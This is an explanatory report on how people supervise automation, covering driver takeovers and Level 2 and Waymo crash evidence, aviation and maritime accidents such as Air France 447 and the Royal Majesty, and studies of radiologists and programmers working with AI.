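Faster takeovers aren't always safer. The slowest average takeover time, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they used some of that time to prepare. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations probably explain part of this, since they force drivers to act fast and are also more dangerous.

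Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving drivers more time instead of trying to make them faster. They discuss an earlier review, which concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate. To give that much notice, the car would have to recognise a problem 300 metres ahead at 110 kilometres an hour, but only about 80 metres ahead in a traffic jam moving at 30. This makes Level 3 much easier to provide in slow traffic.

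These averages probably make takeovers look safer than they are. A crash is most likely when a driver responds very late, perhaps because they have fallen asleep, and some experiments excluded drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

At Level 2 the car may give no alarm, because noticing the problem is the driver's job. Drivers in the Level 2 experiments took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over. The car in the earlier lane-keeping example drifted to the line in 1.8 seconds, so these drivers would, on average, have responded just after it crossed. But Zhang and colleagues included only studies in which drivers had their hands off the wheel. A driver already holding it would probably correct the drift sooner.

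### Where drivers look

Whether a Level 2 driver notices a problem in time depends on what they were doing before it arose. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared Level 2 driving with manual driving.

The study found no overall difference in mental workload between Level 2 and driving by hand, although the measures didn't agree. Drivers tended to rate Level 2 as less work, but the difference wasn't significant. They reacted slightly more slowly to a test signal when using Level 2, which normally indicates more work but may also indicate boredom. Heart rate, brain activity and other physical measures showed no difference. When the experimenters gave drivers a second task in both conditions, they rated driving by hand as clearly harder.

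The results for where drivers looked were more consistent. With Level 2 on, they looked at the road less and at other things more, by about half a standard deviation, conventionally considered a medium effect. This result did not differ significantly between simulator and real-road studies.

It is less clear whether drivers also spent more time on other activities, such as using a phone. In simulators they spent much more, but that finding comes from only three groups of participants. On real roads the difference was small and not statistically significant. In most of the road studies, researchers monitored the drivers or restricted their phone use, so the results may not reflect what people do alone. However, Vasta and Biondi found signs that studies showing no effect were less likely to be published, which would exaggerate the overall difference.

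Experience with the system may also affect how much drivers multitask. In two of the studies, only drivers who were used to Level 2 multitasked more when it was on. In another, people multitasked less when they could choose when to use the system than when researchers told them how to drive.

Supervising a car therefore seems to take about as much mental work as driving it, even though people watch the road less. Vasta and Biondi suspect that drivers look around to relieve boredom. Looking away doesn't by itself prove complacency, but at 110 kilometres an hour a car travels 61 metres during even a two-second glance, the longest that the regulator's distraction guidelines allow.

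Carmakers could do more to keep drivers watching. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many Level 2 systems did not adequately check whether drivers were looking at the road or ready to take control. Many also gave reminders too late or too gently to get the attention of a driver whose mind was wandering.

### Do assisted cars crash less?

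Cars with Level 2 usually also have automatic emergency braking, which brakes only when a collision is imminent. A driver using this feature alone still does all the driving. Any safety benefit of Level 2 has to be measured separately from the large benefit of emergency braking.

*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US regulator, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Vehicles with emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than vehicles without it. The reduction was 55% for crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries.

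PARTS also compared three sets of equipment for staying in lane. A warning only alerts the driver, lane keeping steers the car back when it starts to leave the lane, and lane centring steers all the time. Adding lane centring to a car that already controls its own speed makes it a Level 2 car.

| Equipment | Reduction in crashes where one vehicle leaves the road | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injuries |
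|---|---|---|
| Warning | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Adding continuous steering made almost no difference. However, the crash reports don't show whether a feature was on at the time, and drivers use lane centring far less than emergency braking, which most people leave on permanently. Any benefit from lane centring while it was on could therefore be too diluted to see.

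Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, tried to reduce this problem by looking at the motorways where drivers mostly use Level 2 and the kinds of crash it might prevent. Her study covered Nissan and BMW cars in 17 states. According to the IIHS (2024) summary of the research, Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues without any such features, and Rogues that also had Nissan's Level 2 system had 62% fewer.

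Cicchino found that the extra reduction was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for Level 2, so the system may not be the cause. The differences were also greatest in the dark. Rogues with Level 2 were more likely to have good headlights, which may explain part of the difference. HLDI, the insurance institute's sister organisation, had earlier credited Nissan's system with preventing crashes, in a bulletin that did not compare types of road.

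Level 2 did not significantly reduce lane-departure crashes among BMWs. Cicchino did not analyse their rear-end crashes because the cars with Level 2 also had better emergency braking, and she could not have separated the two effects. She also cites a study of General Motors cars that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between those with and without Super Cruise.

Comparisons of crash rates can mislead if they ignore the type of road. Cicchino notes that in 2021 Americans drove 26% of their miles on interstate motorways but had only 10% of their crashes there, or about a third as many crashes per mile as on other roads. A system used only on interstates would therefore appear to prevent about two thirds of crashes when compared with driving on other roads, even if it had no effect. When another researcher adjusted Tesla's published figures for the amount of motorway driving, the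 crash rates with and without its Autopilot system were closer together than the company had reported.

The cars in Cicchino's study were 5 to 11 years old when she published it, and newer systems may do better. Level 2 might also prevent some crashes and cause others, leaving the total unchanged. The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger. Emergency braking resembles the arrangement Fitts and colleagues proposed for air traffic control in 1951, with the person doing the work and the machine guarding against collisions. A driver who is already steering doesn't have to take over and is less likely to be out of the loop.

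### Cars with no driver

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs Level 4 taxis without a driver in several American cities. Its published safety data show roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Waymo has an interest in this result, and the figure depends on which human drivers it uses for comparison.

In an outside check, IIHS researchers studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had to report even minor scrapes, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

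The remaining 64 crashes in driverless operation amounted to 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure. Crashes were 76% less frequent in Phoenix and 35% less frequent in San Francisco, but 4% more frequent in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

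The two analyses agree, which is reassuring, but they are not fully independent because the driverless mileage in both comes from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The evidence therefore covers only Waymo's cars, in the places where Waymo chose to run them.

The human benchmark also includes drunk or half-asleep drivers, and many older cars without emergency braking. Waymo's lead would be smaller against sober, attentive people in new cars. Its lead over all drivers therefore can't be compared directly with the Level 2 results, which come from similar cars with and without the system.

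Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three of the cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that there was no collision.

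The company then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second such pause of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. Its taxis were still running on city streets in mid-November.

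A good record on city streets doesn't guarantee one on freeways. A driverless car needs a way to reach a safe state when it can't continue, and stopping is usually easier on a street at 40 kilometres an hour than on a freeway at 110. Cones and police officers also change the normal rules of the road, and a human driver would understand most of these changes at a glance.

### Two routes to automated driving

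Most carmakers add automation gradually to cars that their customers supervise. Waymo removes the driver altogether, but only within a limited area.

The gradual route has the advantage of being widely available. More than half of new models in 2023 were available with Level 2, and their owners can drive them in places that no driverless taxi serves. The driver is there to deal with cones, police officers and anything else the car can't handle. In principle, the two should also be safer together than either alone, since each can catch the other's mistakes.

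The safety of a supervised car depends on how the driver's attention changes as the car improves. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99 out of 100. One mistake then gets through every million miles. If a better car makes a mistake only every 100,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches 80 out of 100, one gets through every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before. The driver would have to catch 90 out of 100 for the better car to be as safe as the first.

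These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly drivers' attention falls as their cars improve. If it falls slowly, the gradual route gets safer at every step. The findings on where drivers look give reason to worry that it falls quickly, and crash records so far show no clear safety benefit.

Level 3 is meant to avoid the problem by warning drivers before they need to take over, so that they no longer have to watch. This works only if the car can detect its own limits early enough. The cars that drove into the construction closure seem not to have detected that they needed help, and a Level 3 car with the same fault would not have alerted its driver.

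Removing the driver avoids takeovers on the road, although Waymo's cars can still get help from remote staff. The designers have to build an automatic fallback from the start because they can't leave difficult cases to a driver. A single operator is also easier to hold accountable than millions of private drivers. California could take every driverless Waymo off its freeways with one order, but making every Level 2 owner watch the road would be much harder.

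The drawback is that the service covers few places and can disappear from some of them overnight. This approach also still needs human supervision while the cars are being developed. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted as serious enough to report to the police, 25 happened while a person was supervising. After the California order, Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). These supervisors do the job for a living, whereas a Level 2 owner may be supervising after a long day at work.

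So far, driverless cars confined to a limited area have a better safety record than Level 2 cars, which a driver supervises, although the evidence comes largely from one company and from city streets. Most journeys are outside any such area, and for those the evidence best supports a car with automatic emergency braking and a driver who does the driving. Level 2 may make a long motorway trip more pleasant, but buyers have little reason yet to pay for it as a safety feature.

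## What happens when trained crews supervise aircraft and ships?

Pilots and ships' officers supervise automation as part of their job, and they have several advantages over the driver of a Level 2 car. Employers select them, train them repeatedly and give them procedures for many kinds of emergency. They usually have a colleague who can notice their mistakes. They often have more time to respond as well, because an airliner cruises about ten kilometres above the ground and a ship in mid-ocean may be hours from anywhere it could run aground.

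The captain of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had almost 11,000 flying hours and had completed three training sessions, three checks and two ground courses in the 15 months before the accident. Most drivers, by contrast, pass one test when they are young and never take another.

Training and procedures help most when a crew knows what the automation is doing and has practised for the situation. In several well-documented accidents, qualified crews misunderstood the automation, and their advantages over an ordinary driver helped them little.

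### Air France 447

Flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. It had three pilots so that they could take turns to rest. At about two in the morning, Universal Time, the captain left the two co-pilots in the cockpit, one flying and one monitoring. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, worked out what happened next from the flight recorders, which searchers raised from the ocean floor almost two years later.

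The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| At once | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
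| 11 seconds | The pilot monitoring says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot flying adds thrust and raises the nose further |
| 1 minute 32 seconds | The pilot monitoring takes control without saying so, and the pilot flying takes it back |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
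| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots have to lower the nose to recover. The pilot monitoring noticed early that the aircraft was climbing and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing to about 38,000 feet. It then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

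The stall warning may have added to the confusion. It sounded for 54 seconds and stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the stall was getting worse. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

A pilot had the controls almost immediately, which is an excellent takeover by the measure used in driving experiments. But the BEA found that the crew never recognised the stall and never connected the lost airspeed with the right procedure, setting a known nose angle and thrust instead of relying on the speed reading. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither co-pilot had training in flying by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings. The captain had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but was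 out of the cockpit for the first minute and a half.

Airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator tests mostly kept control of the aircraft but struggled to work out what was wrong. The crew of flight 447 failed to do either. Having a second pilot helped somewhat, because one pilot noticed the climb, but that pilot didn't insist on a descent or keep control after taking it.

### A system missing from the manual

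The crew of flight 447 knew that their autopilot had disconnected, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX faced an automated system that kept acting on false information and that Boeing had left out of their manual. The system, called MCAS, moved the tailplane to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX until the aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people.

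The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the tailplane and landed safely. So pilots could save the aircraft without having heard of MCAS, but they had to recognise, amid several other warnings, that a procedure for a different fault would work.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the crash. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced another false sensor reading and switched off the tailplane motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tailplane by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people. Knowing about MCAS was therefore not enough to prevent a second crash. Regulators grounded the MAX until Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors.

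Better training might have prevented the flight 447 accident. The MAX crews also had too little information and training, but their main problem was a design that let one faulty sensor cause an emergency.

### One pilot awake

Some aircraft makers want to let one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights such as Air France 447 carry extra pilots so that two can always be on duty. If one were enough during the cruise, airlines could operate some of these flights with fewer pilots.

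*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the aircraft makers' case for letting one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests. The makers argue that automation already does much of the work in cruise, and that new equipment could make up for the absent pilot by reducing the workload and detecting whether the pilot on duty had fallen ill. The pilot on duty would wake the other if anything complicated came up. European guidance already lets one of two pilots nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would extend this practice, leaving one pilot alone for two to two and a half hours.

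This report is part of a research project that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned to find out whether the arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The researchers surveyed pilots, interviewed people in the industry and ran two simulator experiments. One, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined tiredness and boredom. The other, which EASA dates to September 2024, tested how crews in an A350 simulator coped with failures.

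In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue when only one pilot was on duty. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

A pilot who has just been woken may not be able to help quickly. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The experiment did not find that it harmed performance, and crews dealt with an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. A loss of cabin pressure would be harder to handle, because at 35,000 feet people have only 15 to 30 seconds before lack of oxygen leaves them unable to help themselves. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

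A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned.

Rutten and colleagues knew of no single instrument that could detect every form of pilot incapacity. Human colleagues are imperfect at this too, and took an average of a minute and a half to notice in a 1971 study in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

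EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, having one pilot at the controls cannot be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two. It did not find that one pilot would be less safe. The makers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems, so the researchers could not assess how well those would work. EASA now wants the value of new cockpit technology demonstrated on flights with two pilots first. In *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), AFM.aero expected Airbus to continue its research.

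Pilots' unions oppose the idea. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them at European level, argues that it would remove highly qualified safety professionals from the cockpit and that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. According to FLYER, the association considers the plan stalled for now.

The unions have jobs to protect and the makers have aircraft to sell, but some medical specialists share the unions' concerns. In *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) write that sensors for detecting incapacity are either unavailable or not reliable enough. They add that data from flights with extra pilots cannot predict how boredom and in-flight sleep would affect crews under the new arrangement. Simons also worked on the EASA project, so the paper is not fully independent of it.

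Flight 447 partly supports each side. Two pilots were at the controls and the aircraft still crashed, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety. But the captain took about 50 seconds to return after the first call, and by then the aircraft was falling fast. A pilot who had to wake up first would probably have taken longer and been less able to help.

### An aircraft that lands itself

Many airliners can land automatically in fog, but the crew first has to choose the runway and set up the approach. Garmin's emergency Autoland, introduced in 2019 for smaller aircraft, does both itself, so it can land the aircraft when no pilot is able to fly.

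Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025 (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*). A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It selected an airport near Denver, flew the aircraft there and landed it safely.

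Garmin's Autoland system broadcast a message that included the words "pilot incapacitation" and announced a landing in 19 minutes, according to King Air Magazine. But both pilots were conscious. FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* explains that they could have switched the system off, but chose to monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the operator described leaving it on as a conservative judgement.

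The landing is good evidence that Autoland can work outside a test, although we can learn little from one success about how often it would fail. The system also gave two healthy pilots a useful option in a difficult situation. But it engaged because of the cabin pressure, not because it detected anything wrong with the pilots, and its message gave air traffic controllers false information about their condition. An airliner with one pilot on duty would need a much better way to detect whether that pilot could still fly.

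### The Royal Majesty

A ship's crew may have hours to correct a mistake, but only if someone notices it. On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The following evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), ruled out bad weather, tiredness and missing qualifications as causes.

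About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. It chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It could also have set off a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

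The autopilot could not recognise the change, so it steered by the estimated position. Wind and waves pushed the ship off course by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour. The error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours.

The officers checked the ship's position, but used the same faulty data to do so. Every hour they marked the GPS position on a chart. They also relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also estimating the position from the same speed and heading, the two agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm stayed silent. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the right position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer and the navigator said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had done so deliberately.

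As the ship approached land, the officers interpreted what they saw to fit the map on their screen. The chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck.

On the next watch, lookouts reported a yellow light and, soon after, several red lights. The officer in charge acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Because the GPS showed the ship on course, the officer told the master that the second buoy in the lanes had appeared, without ever having seen it. A lookout later reported blue and white water straight ahead, and again the officer did nothing. The ship ran aground almost two hours after the lookouts saw the first light.

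The NTSB said the officers were "sailing the map display". They had become complacent about a system that had worked well for three and a half years, and none of them had served on a ship with such an integrated bridge before. A depth alarm, which did not depend on the GPS, might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The crew normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but that day it was still at the harbour setting of zero.

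### HMNZS Manawanui

The crew of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship, thought their automation had failed when it was working, the reverse of the Royal Majesty officers' mistake. On 5 October 2024 the ship was surveying uncharted water near a reef off Samoa. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* used bridge recordings to reconstruct what happened.

At 18:14:47, about half a nautical mile from the reef, the officer in charge of the ship's movements tried to turn right. The ship kept going straight because the autopilot was holding it on course for the reef. The officer increased power and then ordered full reverse power, but the thrusters, propeller units that drive and steer the ship, kept pushing it forward. It sped up from about 6 knots to nearly 11 and struck the reef 3 minutes and 12 seconds after the attempted turn.

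The chief of the navy said in RNZ's *Manawanui sinking report released* (2024) that the crew thought the thrusters had failed. They were wrong, but the procedure for a thruster failure would still have restored control, because its first step is to turn off the autopilot. Nobody turned it off until 18:27:40, almost ten minutes after the ship hit the reef, and by then the crew could not get the ship off. The ship caught fire and sank, but all 75 people on board escaped.

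A second person on the bridge was assigned to supervise the officer, but had not completed all the training on the thrusters. Neither the supervisor nor the captain had the navy's endorsement to operate this ship. The crew had planned to practise dealing with engineering failures that morning, but did not because the ship was too close to the reef.

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors besides the direct causes, including inadequate training, supervision and risk management. Having a professional crew is much less of an advantage if the employer doesn't prepare it for the work.

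### Ships with nobody on board

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is preparing for ships that need fewer people on board or none. It began reviewing its rules in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and defined four degrees of autonomy for the review.

| Degree | Who or what controls the ship? | Is there a crew on board? |
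|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew, with some functions automated | Yes |
| 2 | People elsewhere, by remote control | Yes, and it can take over |
| 3 | People elsewhere, by remote control | No |
| 4 | The ship's own systems | Not necessarily |

The IMO's first three degrees for ships mainly indicate where the people are, whereas the levels for cars specify who has to notice and respond to a problem. A Degree 3 ship may need as much supervision as any other ship, but from people on land.

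In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code covers cargo ships and requires them to be as safe as conventional ones, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

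The IMO's safety code covers remotely operated and autonomous ships even if they have a crew on board, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even from land. If the crew is removed, the master is therefore still responsible for the ship but has less direct knowledge of what is happening to it.

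Few ships sail without a crew so far, although trials are becoming more common, according to SWZ|Maritime's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships* (2026). The owner of the Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship that carries fertiliser along a short stretch of the Norwegian coast, took a gradual approach. It planned for the ship to sail without a crew eventually, monitored by staff at a centre on land. When the ship entered commercial service in 2022, it still had a crew on board who could supervise the automatic navigation and take over if necessary.

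People supervising a ship from land would depend even more on instruments than the Royal Majesty's officers did. That ship's lookouts saw lights that didn't fit the map, and its master felt it lean sharply minutes before it ran aground. A remote centre would need cameras and other sensors to pick up such clues, and staff who would act on them.

### How much time each vehicle leaves

These accidents gave people far longer to respond than a car drifting out of its lane would.

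| Vehicle | Time to respond | Can it simply stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Car drifting at 110 km/h | 1.8 seconds before it reaches the line | Yes, within seconds, but other traffic may hit it |
| Air France 447 | 46 seconds from the autopilot disconnecting to the continuous stall warning | No, it has to keep flying until it lands |
| HMNZS Manawanui | About 3 minutes from the attempted turn to the reef | Yes, if the crew has control of the thrusters |
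| Royal Majesty | Almost 2 hours from the first unexpected light to the grounding | Yes, with enough room |

How long a crew has to respond depends on the situation as much as on the vehicle. If an airliner drifts slightly off its route in mid-ocean, the crew may have many minutes to correct it, but if the cabin loses pressure, they have seconds to put on their masks. In a 2022 accident report, the NTSB noted that ships require quicker reactions in channels and harbours than in open water, and that rules or advice often discourage or prohibit using an autopilot in narrow channels and harbour entrances.

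By Bainbridge's test, the crews of flight 447 and the Manawanui had time for a practised response but little time to work out an unfamiliar problem. The Royal Majesty's officers had plenty of time for both, and could have slowed down, compared the GPS with Loran-C and called the master. But more time would not have helped unless something had first made them doubt the map.

The simplest fallback for a ship in open water is to stop, although the ship takes a while to lose speed and may then drift. A car can stop much faster but may need to find a safe place first. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so either the pilots or the machine must keep it flying until it lands. The King Air was still 19 minutes from landing when it broadcast its message with Autoland in control.

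## How does partial automation change skilled work done alone?

Programmers and radiologists mostly check a machine's finished output and, unlike drivers, can usually pause to think. For them, the hard part is deciding which results to accept.

### When the pair does worse than one of them

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever scored higher. This second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because picking the higher score afterwards favours whichever side was lucky.

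The losses came from tasks that ended in a decision, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and automation together did better on average than either alone, but only about a tenth of the papers covered such tasks. The researchers showed that the combination did better at creation than at decisions, but not that it reliably improved creation.

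Relative skill also mattered. Combinations gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives an example of each:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fake hotel reviews from real ones | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If a person judging hotel reviews makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, the two disagree on about 48 reviews in 100, and the AI is right on about 33 of them. Someone who always deferred to the AI would settle nearly seven in ten disagreements correctly. To improve on the AI, a person has to beat that rate at a task where people working alone do little better than chance. The combined score of 69% implies that people settled only about six in ten disagreements correctly.

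People classifying birds were in a better position because they knew enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes and could still use its suggestions for pictures they were unsure about.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) update the earlier analysis with 420 papers on generative AI only, almost none of which it had included. As before, people with AI outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

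The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the data may be wrong. But two analyses of different systems, using different methods, had the same main result.

In the newer experiments, AI was much better than people at decisions and about as good as them at creation. Relative skill may therefore explain much of the earlier contrast between the two kinds of task. If so, adding a person will lower the quality of more decisions as AI improves. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

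### Radiologists and a second opinion

One might expect radiologists, as experts, to use AI's advice better than people guessing at hotel reviews. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers scored the answers against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

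The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make the radiologists more accurate.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also wrongly treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it and their own view were based on the same X-ray.

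Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. An X-ray shows a shadow that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. An AI that analysed the same shadow also reports 40%. Its report adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by six again and reaches 36 to 9, or 80%.

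A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight loses only some of its benefit, but one who counts the same evidence twice can be less accurate than without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that hospitals would do best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using AI. Many more patients would benefit from having both if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly.

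Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have recommended a clear separation of roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The evidence for it comes from one 2019 AI system and from radiologists reading old cases.

Radiologists who use detection software every day may learn when to trust it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a hospital system that introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off.

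The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have become complacent. Either would lead to fewer rejections, so the rejection rate can't be used to tell which happened. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the software's alerts agreed with 91% of the clots it flagged. Those who did so for 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both agreed with 81%. The 8% group probably ignored the software and relied on their own reading, while the 45% group probably examined its findings closely. A hospital that tracked only agreement could not tell these two groups apart.

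The number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. Patients' death rates hardly changed, which is evidence against serious harm, but death rates depend on much besides how well radiologists read scans.

### How much faster programmers work

In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI. The study used tools from early 2025, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

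METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because the developers with the most to gain from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some refused to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The true saving was therefore probably larger.

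One way to avoid this problem is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot shows how much a better model helps but not how much AI helps overall.

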